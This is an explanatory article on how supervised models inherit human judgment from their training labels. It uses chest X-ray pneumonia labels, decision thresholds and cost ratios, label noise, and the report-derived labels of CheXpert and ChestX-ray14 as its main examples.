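# Whose judgment a model inherits from its training labels

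## Labels, their sources, and the claim that experts are not needed

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or model, learns from examples that already have answers. An X-ray image might be labeled "pneumonia", a loan application "defaulted", or an online comment "toxic". During training, the model produces an answer for each example, compares it with the recorded one, and adjusts its internal numbers so that its next answer is closer. It can then give answers for new examples.

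A label is the answer attached to a training example. The AI glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes labelling as "attaching descriptive information to data". It adds that people contribute to supervised learning mainly at this stage, after which the algorithm trains on its own.

Earlier programs for such tasks, known as expert systems, worked from rules. A specialist explained how to reach a conclusion, and a programmer turned the explanation into instructions, such as to give a warning whenever a patient takes two drugs that interact. In *Predicting the Future*, an article for physicians, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) compared an expert system to an ideal medical student, who applies general principles to new patients, and machine learning to a doctor in residency, who learns rules from cases.

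Obermeyer and Emanuel used a chest X-ray as their example. A conventional statistical model might take the radiologist's reading ("normal", "effusion") as one of its inputs and predict an outcome such as death. They proposed using the image's pixels as input instead, and asked "why not let the data speak for themselves?" They also warned, among other things, that hospitals collect data unevenly, since doctors order a lactate test for only a small and unrepresentative group of patients. Their proposal removes the radiologist's reading from the input, but the model can still be trained to predict death only because someone chose that outcome and someone else recorded it.

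### What a label stands for

People who use a model seldom want the label itself. They want to know the target construct, such as how ill a patient is or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Often no database contains it, so developers train the model on a recorded quantity that stands in for it, called a proxy label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists cost of care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. In its notation, *Y\** is the target construct and *Y* is the proxy. A model given inputs *X* learns the probability of *Y* given *X*, but its users tend to read the output as the probability of *Y\** given *X*.

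How far that reading is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose model predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it does not measure diligence, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and the other jobs available.

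Mukundan and colleagues separate three faults that a record can have. It can contain errors, it can accurately measure the wrong thing, or it can leave out some kinds of people. Better accuracy against the available labels does not fix the last two faults. Their example of a good proxy is an ophthalmologist's grading of a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease, which has a clear connection with the disease because the disease leaves visible marks on the retina.

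A reference standard is the procedure whose verdict counts as correct when a model is scored. The FDA defines it as the "best available method" for establishing the true state of the thing under examination, and lists "gold standard" and "ground truth" as synonyms. The best available method can still be wrong, however. In imaging, the candidates include tissue samples, follow-up scans, a different kind of scan, later outcomes and the judgment of human readers, according to the primer *Deep learning workflow in radiology*. Choosing among them can be hard. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, on the diagnosis of endometriosis, points out that a model trained on one expert radiologist's labels may just replicate that radiologist's opinion. CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" in its 2024 update. It also requires researchers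 to report the annotators' qualifications and training, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*.

Label provenance covers who or what produced a label, from what information, under which instructions and for what purpose. Published datasets include very little of this information. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, scored four well-known public datasets and found that they met an average of 0.4 of its five provenance criteria, or 8%. One of them, a collection of lung scans, had a published annotation protocol but withheld which reader had made each mark. The other three had no provenance for individual annotations. The datasets predate the standard, and *VIDS* attributes the gap to the lack of any earlier rule requiring such records. Without those records, it is hard to tell whose judgment a label carries.

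Some labels also contain a value judgment. This is a judgment about what matters, how much it matters, or what ought to be done, and facts alone do not settle it. People who read an X-ray may disagree about whether it shows a shadow in the lung, but that is a question of fact. Deciding how much worse it is to miss a case of pneumonia than to give someone unnecessary antibiotics requires a value judgment.

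### One X-ray, four labels

A patient arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. The doctor suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray. Years later, a team wants to train a model on that X-ray and thousands like it, and needs a label for each.

Obermeyer and Emanuel thought that unclear gold standards would slow the training of models for conditions such as sepsis, unlike radiology, where models learn from "binary judgments" such as malignant or benign. Pneumonia looks more like sepsis in this respect. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,385 adults whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. Only about half still had the diagnosis at discharge. The others had different lung conditions, heart trouble or kidney trouble, among other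 things. The Hannover rate should not be applied to other hospitals, because the hospital is a transplant centre with unusually complicated patients, and the paper cites multicentre cohorts in which closer to 12% of diagnoses were discordant. However, CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports a similarly high rate in US veterans' hospitals, where the diagnosis changed between arrival and discharge in more than half of the patients treated for pneumonia.

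A Canadian study bears most directly on labels because emergency doctors and an expert panel diagnosed the same children. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, the doctors diagnosed typical bacterial pneumonia in 126 of 247 children (51%), and the panel diagnosed it in 44 (18%). Their agreement on bacterial pneumonia was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Training labels taken from the doctors would include nearly three times as many cases of bacterial pneumonia as labels taken from the panel.

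The team with the emergency X-rays has at least four places to look for a label.

| Source of the label | What a "yes" records | Who produced it | Why the record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | The radiologist wrote that the image suggests pneumonia | A radiologist, and a program that turned the text into a label | To advise the treating doctor |
| Billing code | The hospital reported a pneumonia code for the visit | The treating doctor, and a coder who applied the coding rules | Payment and statistics |
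| Return visit within ten days | The patient came back to the hospital | The patient, the staff who treated and discharged the patient, and whoever chose ten days | Hospital administration |
| Vote of paid non-experts | Most of the workers answered yes | The workers, and whoever wrote their question and instructions | To train a model |

Suppose a radiologist writes that a shadow in the right lung "may represent pneumonia". The emergency doctor notes "probable pneumonia", prescribes antibiotics and sends the patient home. The patient recovers and does not come back. Three of five paid workers who look at the image tick "pneumonia". The four labels for this image are, in that order, uncertain, no, no and yes, and they can differ this way without anyone having made a mistake.

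In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the best-known chest X-ray datasets, with 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They wrote a program that searches each X-ray's report for 14 observations and marks them as present, absent or uncertain. They included pneumonia "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to cover images that suggested infection. A clinical diagnosis draws on symptoms and tests as well as the image, so a radiologist with only the image has good reason to be uncertain. In the training set, the program marked pneumonia as present in 4,576 studies and as uncertain in 15,658. In ChestX-ray14, another large collection, the labelling process often reduced uncertain findings to yes or no, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

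The billing code is "no" because the patient went home. American coders follow CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines*, the current national rules for diagnosis codes. For an outpatient, they may not code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable", and must record the symptoms or the abnormal test result instead. For a hospital inpatient whose diagnosis at discharge is "probable", they should "code the condition as if it existed or was established". If the doctor had admitted this patient and written the same two words at discharge, the same image would have been labeled "yes".

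The return-visit label is "no" for a different reason: the antibiotics may have worked. Guerdan and colleagues stress that a record shows the outcome only under the action somebody took. The data don't show what would have happened to this patient without treatment. The label would also be "no" for a patient who got worse and went to another hospital, and "yes" for one who came back with a broken wrist, unless the team had excluded such visits.

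The radiology primer classes novices as "weak" labellers and experts as "strong" ones. It also classes programs that extract labels from written reports as weak, so a radiologist's own opinion can reach a model as a weak label. A majority vote loses information whoever votes, because three votes to two gives the same "yes" as five to none. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that when specialists classify bone marrow cells, a majority vote suppresses their disagreement and leaves a definite label on a borderline case.

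### Three strengths of the claim

People often say that systems which learn from data have no need of experts. A domain expert here is a person with trained knowledge of a field, such as a radiologist. The statement comes in three strengths:

- No expert rules: no domain expert has to write down how to get from the input to the answer.
- No expert labels: no domain expert has to supply the answers from which the model learns.
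- No expert choice of target: no domain expert has to decide what the model should predict.

In CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues gave a neural network the pixels and the labels, but no rules about what any disease looks like. On a test set of 500 studies, the network outperformed all three comparison radiologists on three of five conditions. Pneumonia was not among the five. So nobody had to write expert rules for the step from image to answer.

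Radiologists took part in every other step. They had written the reports. One radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports to establish which observations a program could extract, and several compiled the list of phrases for the program to look for. The consensus of five more was the reference standard for the test. The labelling stage also brought back hand-written rules. For example, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt, but a simple rule for the word "exclude" would turn it into a "no", so the team added a rule that catches "cannot exclude" first.

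CheXpert shows that a network's success without expert rules is not evidence about whether experts are needed for labels or targets, because the team had settled both before training began. CheXpert alone does not prove that the work was impossible without radiologists, even though it used them.

The return-visit label shows how the two remaining claims differ. A hospital could train a model on it without asking a radiologist to label anything, so "no expert labels" might well hold for that model. But somebody would still have had to choose return visits as the label rather than death or days in hospital, a limit of ten days rather than thirty, and returns for any reason rather than only for breathing trouble. Some of those choices depend on medical facts, such as how quickly an untreated pneumonia gets worse. Others depend on which outcomes are bad enough to count, which is a value judgment.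 Whether a doctor must make that judgment, rather than a patient or a hospital manager, is a separate question.

Developers seldom ask experts to help choose what a system should predict. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. Experts helped decide what the system should predict in four papers, and far more often supplied data or facts. Because the search selected papers with a stated interest in expertise, that share is unlikely to be higher across the field as a whole. The review's count does not show whether leaving experts out of the decision made the systems worse.

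Several groups claim that experts are not needed, some more strongly than others. Clinical researchers such as Obermeyer and Emanuel want models to learn from what happens to patients and rely less on doctors' readings. Many machine-learning engineers hold that general methods with enough data and computing power overtake hand-built knowledge, though this is primarily a claim about rules. Buyers of crowd labels maintain that enough cheap votes can replace an expert's opinion. Some sceptics about moral expertise hold that nobody's training gives their judgment extra weight on what ought to be done, so ordinary people may supply the labels as well as anyone.

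## How a label passes a judgment to a model

Training a model means reducing its total penalty under a formula called a loss function. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is logistic loss. If the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p* when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "no". A confident answer therefore gets a small penalty when it matches the label and a large one when it does not.

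Suppose a training set contains 100 X-rays that look alike to the model, and a radiologist marked 70 of them "yes". If the model outputs 50% for all of them, the average penalty is 0.69. An output of 90% gives 0.76, and 70% gives 0.61, the lowest possible. In general, if a share *q* of similar images has the label "yes" and the model outputs *p* for each, the average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most standard losses have it.

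The share *q* describes the labels, not the patients, so a well-trained model estimates the probability that the labeller would say yes to an image like this one. That equals the probability of disease only if, among similar images, the labeller says yes exactly as often as the disease is present. Any difference between the two probabilities is another case of the gap between *Y* and *Y\**, which follows a predictable pattern when the label is a yes-or-no judgment.

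### The cost ratio inside a "yes"

A labeller can seldom be certain. Suppose the labeller thinks that a patient has pneumonia with probability *r*. There are two ways to be wrong: a false alarm, with a cost of *C*_FP (for "false positive"), and a missed case, with a cost of *C*_FN (for "false negative"). Right answers cost nothing. Saying yes then has an expected cost of (1 − *r*) × *C*_FP, and saying no has an expected cost of *r* × *C*_FN. Yes is the cheaper answer whenever *r* is above

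*t* = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

This *t* is the decision threshold, and it depends only on the cost ratio, *C*_FN divided by *C*_FP. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if a missed case is 99 times as bad.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a labeller's threshold how bad they treat each error as being. A labeller who says yes once the risk reaches 10% acts as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. They may never have compared the two errors, and may have learned the habit from a teacher or adopted it for fear of a lawsuit, but their labels are the same as if they had chosen that ratio deliberately.

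Since weighing a missed pneumonia against unnecessary antibiotics takes a value judgment, every yes-or-no label given under uncertainty contains one.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher of science Rudner reached a similar conclusion in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His premise was that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

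The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that scientists take this risk well before they accept any theory, including when they classify their data. The main example is a labelling task. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists using a new classification system still could not agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote.

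A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. If the pathologist calls them all cancerous, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and industry pays for rules that are too strict. Hiding the dose from the pathologists could not fully solve the problem, because they could recognize slides from the two higher doses by the liver damage, and those slides had most of the borderline growths.

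According to Douglas, values can help a reader decide how much evidence is enough, but wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it. A low threshold for pneumonia is therefore different from wishful thinking, and two honest, competent readers can have different thresholds.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both of them, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can decide based on how bad a mistake would be.

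Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which requires the same value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. He also conceded that there was no satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that textbooks list the laws of physics without probabilities. Douglas objects that people who use science often never learn about the earlier choices, such as what to do with borderline slides, and so cannot apply their own values to them. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends a stronger version of it for scientists who advise policy makers.

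Much of this dispute does not matter for training labels, because someone who has to tick "yes" or "no" is accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, whether or not scientists must. Jeffrey's objection to a single verdict on the vaccine applies more strongly to a public dataset, whose labellers cannot know who will use it or for what. A labeller could also use his remedy and write "20%" instead of "yes". Rudner's reply still has some force, because the labeller must at some point stop thinking and settle on a number. But "20%" does not depend on how bad it is to miss a pneumonia in the way that "yes" does.

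### The ratio behind millions of pneumonia diagnoses

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimated this cost ratio for pneumonia. They used records from the Veterans Health Administration, the largest health care system in the United States. Its emergency departments ordered about 5.5 million chest X-rays between 1999 and 2015. After they excluded some cases, such as patients with another recent chest X-ray, the analysis covered 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists.

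Radiologists differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia, but this alone is little evidence of their values, since some might see sicker patients. In these hospitals, an X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so the assignment is close to random among patients who come to the same place at similar times. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would receive a diagnosis, but hardly predicted whether the patient's radiologist had a high diagnosis rate. Some imbalance remained in the full sample, so they repeated the main analysis in 44 locations where radiologists saw patients of similar ages, and found the same pattern.

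A radiologist's diagnosis rate is the share of their patients with a recorded diagnosis of pneumonia around the time of the X-ray. The miss rate is the share who left without that diagnosis but received it within the next ten days. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. For miss rates, the same move would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

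These two rates make it possible to separate skill from preferences, meaning how much weight a radiologist gives to each kind of mistake. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and see similar patients, but one diagnoses pneumonia in 12 of every 100 and the other in 9. The first must have a lower threshold. Some of the three extra patients will have pneumonia, so the first radiologist should miss fewer cases, by between zero and three per 100. In the data, however, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, by about 0.29 percentage points for each extra percentage point of diagnosis. Differences in threshold alone cannot produce this pattern, so the radiologists must differ in skill.

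To measure both, Chan and colleagues built a statistical model in which each radiologist sees a blurred version of the patient's true condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above some cutoff. For a given amount of blur, lowering the cutoff catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the rate of cases caught against the rate of false alarms for every cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is higher for a more skilled radiologist. A radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates fix a single point on this plot, and the curve through that point gives the radiologist's skill. The curve's slope there, combined with how common pneumonia is, gives the cost ratio, which is how many extra false alarms the radiologist accepts to catch one more case.

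On average, radiologists treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. Since the threshold *t* is 1 / (1 + ratio), the average ratio gives a threshold of 1 / 7.71, or about 13%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give about 15% and 11%. On this estimate, a typical "yes" means only that the chance of pneumonia was above about one in eight.

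The ratio may not reflect the radiologist's judgment alone, because the treating doctor makes the diagnosis in consultation with the radiologist and both influence the threshold. The estimate also counts any departure from the best cutoff as a preference, so a radiologist who overestimates their own skill would appear to have unusual preferences, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can tell afterwards which of the treated patients had pneumonia, so the estimate also relies on assumptions about the shape of the ROC curves. The broad findings held up when the economists changed the sample and several of these assumptions, but the figure of 6.71 is probably not accurate to two decimal places.

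The study also shows why it is risky to infer labellers' values from a count of their labels. Radiologists who are less skilled at reading images are left with more patients whose risk is uncertain but above 13%. If they care about missed cases as much as their colleagues do, it makes sense for them to diagnose more people. When Chan and colleagues removed differences in skill from their model, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39%. Removing differences in preferences reduced it by 29%. A set of labels with many "yes" answers may therefore come from labellers who especially fear missing a case, or from labellers who are less skilled at detecting one.

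### Three groups of patients, two sets of labels

An invented example shows what a model does with such labels. There are 3,000 X-rays in three groups of 1,000. Pneumonia is present in 5% of patients in the first group, 20% in the second and 60% in the third. The model can tell the groups apart but cannot distinguish between X-rays within a group. Two labellers both judge each risk correctly, but one says yes above 13% and the other only above 50%.

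| True risk | Label at a 13% threshold | Output of a model trained on it | Label at a 50% threshold | Output of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 0% | No | 0% |
| 20% | Yes | 100% | No | 0% |
| 60% | Yes | 100% | Yes | 100% |

A model trained on the patients' true conditions would output 5%, 20% and 60%. Neither of these models does, although both labellers knew the exact risks. For the middle group, one model outputs 100% and the other 0%. Each would score 100% on a test graded against its own labeller's answers.

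Which model is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The first model misses 50 cases of pneumonia and raises 1,200 false alarms, and the second misses 250 and raises 400. If a missed case is 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, the first model's mistakes are equivalent to about 1,536 false alarms and the second's to about 2,078, so the first is better. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the second is better, with 650 mistakes to the first's 1,250. A hospital that buys either model also adopts the labeller's weighting of the two mistakes.

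The hospital cannot undo that choice by moving the cutoff on the model's output. The first model outputs 100% for patients with a 20% risk and for those with a 60% risk, so no cutoff separates them. The second model also gives the same output for risks of 5% and 20%.

Real labellers are less consistent, and their disagreements can make the output look more like a risk. Suppose each of the two labellers labels half of the images in every group. The middle group then has 500 "yes" labels and 500 "no" labels, and the model outputs 50%. This is the share of labels that came from the labeller with the lower threshold. The risk of pneumonia is still 20%, but a doctor might read the output as an even chance.

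### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Who Said What* that a model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its data. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, replacing some of the correct labels with wrong digits chosen at random. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

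This happens because the wrong labels are spread across several digits. If 1,000 images of a 7 have labels that are wrong 80% of the time, about 200 are still labeled "7". The other 800 labels are divided among nine digits, so each wrong digit gets only about 89. "7" is still the most common label, and a model that learns how often each label occurs will give it the highest probability.

These mistakes are random and independent of one another, so they cancel out over many examples, but they make training less efficient. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels of this quality contain about as much information as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, they needed about 1,000 correct labels to get the same result as the 60,000 noisy ones.

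A labeller who read every 7 as a 1 and every other digit correctly would be right about 90% of the time, since about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A model trained on these labels would also call every 7 a 1, and a million more examples labelled the same way would only reinforce the error. It would misread about 10% of digits, more than the 8.23% misread by the network whose labels were wrong four times out of five. This error is systematic, meaning that the labeller makes the same mistake each time, so averaging does not remove it. Guan and colleagues include this condition when they say that a network can outperform its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

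Yes-or-no labels work the same way. Suppose that several radiologists look for a shadow in the lung, and each gets a random 20% of the images wrong. Then 80% of the labels will be "yes" for images with a shadow, and 20% for images without one. If the model can learn to tell the two groups apart, it will output an 80% probability of "yes" for the first group and 20% for the second. With a cutoff of 50%, it is right every time, while each radiologist is right only 80% of the time.

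Random errors cancel out when a user only needs to know which answer is more likely, but they still distort the probabilities. The model outputs 20% even for images without any shadow, so a user who applied a 13% cutoff would flag every image in the set.

Guan and colleagues also worked with real disagreement among experts. Their training set had 126,522 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor regrading an image repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with a panel of retina specialists on 23.83% of test images. The researchers then trained a network to predict what each doctor would say, with a separate output for each of the 30 busiest doctors and one for all the rest. Averaging these predictions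 reduced that rate to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.58%.

Recording who gave each label helps, but this method cannot correct an error that all the doctors share. The network was trained to learn the weights by matching the opinions of other doctors in the same group, without any outside information about the patients' eyes. If every doctor had graded one kind of mark too harshly, the weights would not have shown it. The test would have revealed the mistake only if the specialists had graded such marks differently.

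A shared cost ratio behaves like a systematic error, though it need not be a mistake. Radiologists at the veterans' hospitals had similar thresholds, with the middle 80% between about 11% and 15%, far below 50%. Averaging the diagnoses of thousands of them would even out many individual misreadings, but the threshold would stay near 13%. A model trained on their diagnoses could become better than any one of them at spotting pneumonia and still reproduce their judgment of how bad it is to miss a case.

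### Applying the costs after training

Developers can avoid mixing labels with judgments about how bad each error is by training the model with a standard loss, so that it estimates a probability, and leaving the threshold to the user. A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia 20 times as bad as a false alarm would act on any risk above 1/21, or about 5%. Another hospital could use the same model with a different threshold. Jeffrey proposed the same division of labour for scientists, who would assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

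Many developers instead account for the harm of each kind of error during training. If they consider a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the penalty for images labeled "pneumonia" by 99. Autor, Philip Marx and two other economists found that this can backfire, even though it seems a sensible way to convey users' priorities to the model.

The researchers trained one neural network on a public collection of chest X-rays using the 99-to-1 weights. They trained another on the same X-rays with a standard loss and applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. They scored both on the weighted penalty, which the first network had been trained to reduce. Over five runs for pneumonia, the second approach's penalty was 6.96% lower on average. That approach also did 5.82% better on a measure of how useful the final yes-or-no decisions were.

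The three groups of patients help explain why. With 99-to-1 weights, the best output for a true risk *q* becomes 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*). Risks of 5%, 20% and 60% turn into outputs of about 84%, 96% and 99%. The difference between the last two groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to about three, so learning to tell them apart does little to reduce the network's loss. Autor and colleagues describe this as two jobs with one incentive, because the weights correctly guide the model's choices but reduce its reward for learning.

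The size of the advantage varied. The weighted penalty was lower for all four chest findings tested, but the quality of the final decisions improved only for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung (by 2.25%). It did not change for an enlarged heart or for infiltration, a vague term for cloudy areas in the lung. According to the paper, training on the weights might still work better in tasks where the early learning is very easy. Earlier research, including a well-known 2001 paper by Charles Elkan, had suggested that the choice would make little difference, but the new paper found that training on the weights can do harm.

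A network trained without error weights did worse on the weighted penalty than one trained with them if nobody corrected its predictions afterwards, so leaving the weights out does not solve the problem either. Somebody still has to choose how to weight the errors against each other, but they can state their choice openly and change it later.

The standard loss removes the developers' cost ratio from training, but the labellers' ratio remains in the labels. If the labellers already applied a 13% threshold, a user who applies the same threshold to the model's output counts the costs twice. Suppose a group of patients has a risk of 8%, but labellers say yes to 30% of them because they misjudge some images. The model outputs 30% for this group, so the hospital treats everyone in it, although its own rule is to treat only patients with a risk above 13%.

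Applying the costs afterwards therefore works properly only with certain labels. The best labels record whether the patient actually had the disease, if such records exist for all kinds of patients and don't depend on someone's yes-or-no reading. Labellers' probability estimates also work if they match outcomes, so that roughly 20% of the patients marked "20%" turn out to be ill.

Graded labels are a partial solution, because a user can choose which grade should count as a yes. They can also improve training. Guan and colleagues trained one network on all five grades of eye disease and another only on whether the disease was serious enough for a referral. The network trained on five grades made fewer mistakes even on the referral question (9.92% against 11.27%). However, somebody still has to choose the thresholds between grades.

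Yes-or-no labels can still be useful if several labellers with different, known thresholds mark the same images. In the invented example, a "yes" from a labeller with a 13% threshold and a "no" from one with a 50% threshold show that the risk is between those two figures. If there is only one threshold and it is unknown, the labels don't give this range. Even an estimate as careful as Chan and colleagues' can show only roughly where a group of labellers set their threshold, and not how far above it any particular patient was.

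## Labels extracted from radiologists' reports

Radiologists write a report on almost every X-ray they read, and hospitals keep these reports with the images. A team that needs hundreds of thousands of labels can extract them from the reports instead of paying experts to look at the images again. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, used reports because they thought crowd workers without medical training could not label the images. Their dataset and CheXpert became two of the most widely used collections of chest X-rays. In both, a program and the dataset's makers alter the radiologist's judgment before a model learns from it.

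### From the image to the label

A radiologist usually starts with a question from the treating doctor, such as whether a feverish patient has pneumonia or whether a breathing tube is in the right place. The radiologist often has earlier scans and the patient's history too. The report typically has a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression, which summarizes the main points. In writing it, the radiologist decides both what the image shows and what the treating doctor needs to know, so anything the radiologist sees but does not mention is missing from labels extracted from the report.

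A program then searches the text. Wang and colleagues had 108,948 X-rays of 32,717 patients from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. With advice from radiologists, they chose eight common findings and searched the reports for them with two existing programs that recognize medical terms. They also wrote grammatical rules for negation. These rules apply "clear of" to all three findings in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a simple search might apply it only to the first.

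The rules also discarded any finding the radiologist was unsure about. "May represent pneumonia" therefore had the same effect on the pneumonia label as "no pneumonia". Wang and colleagues later added six more findings and updated the labels. This larger version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images.

Programs of this kind misread some reports. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on 2,435 hand-annotated reports from another collection. Overall, 90% of the labels it assigned were correct, but only 66% of its pneumonia labels were. The program also appears to have misread one of the paper's sample reports. The radiologist had written that the lungs were "clear without infiltrate or effusion", but the program labelled the image "infiltration".

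The program that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert reads only the Impression section of a report. If any mention there states definitely that a finding is present, the label is "yes", whatever else the report contains. Otherwise, any doubtful mention makes the label "uncertain". If the finding isn't mentioned, the label is blank, and developers usually turn blanks into "no".

Irvin and colleagues also chose the 14 label categories, based on how often a finding appeared in the reports and how much it mattered clinically. They took their terms where possible from the glossary of the Fleischner Society, a chest radiology association. A condition outside the list gets no label of its own, however clearly the radiologist described it.

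Anyone training a model on these labels must decide how to treat the ones marked "uncertain". Irvin and colleagues tried leaving them out, counting them as "no", counting them as "yes", replacing them with a model's own predictions, and treating them as a third answer. They compared the resulting models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 0.858 when uncertain labels counted as "yes" and 0.811 when they counted as "no". For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, "no" did better (0.932 against 0.899), but the difference was not statistically significant.

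The likely reason is that radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation" in a report, and the program marks both as uncertain. When a panel of radiologists looked at such images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. So "possible" may mean "probably" for one finding and "probably not" for another, and the program cannot distinguish the two.

This comparison did not include pneumonia, for which counting doubtful cases as "yes" instead of "no" raises the share of training studies labeled positive from 2.4% to 10.8%. Whoever makes this choice changes the threshold that the model inherits from the radiologists.

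### Checking the labels against the images

Wang and colleagues had compared their labels with reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner compared them with the X-rays, using 50 random images for each ChestX-ray14 label. Because the dataset did not define its labels, Oakden-Rayner applied both a lenient rule, which accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter one closer to normal practice.

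| Label | Correct according to reports (Wang and colleagues) | Correct according to images, lenient rule (Oakden-Rayner) | Correct according to images, stricter rule (Oakden-Rayner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

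The worst label was "emphysema", at 14% even under the lenient rule. Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of these images showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The program had matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. "Pneumothorax" scored 90%, but 80% of those images contained a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, and in many of them the lung no longer looked collapsed. A model could do well on this label by learning to recognize drains, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

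Oakden-Rayner argued that reports describe images incompletely, so even a program that reads them perfectly would produce poor labels. The table supports this only in part. A finding the radiologist leaves out produces a false "no", but the review examined only labels that were present. Omissions could explain some of the errors in the "normal" row, where about a quarter of the images were not plausibly normal. The false "yes" labels need other explanations, such as the program misreading the report or a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms. Some may be the reviewer's own errors, since one person judged images of reduced quality.

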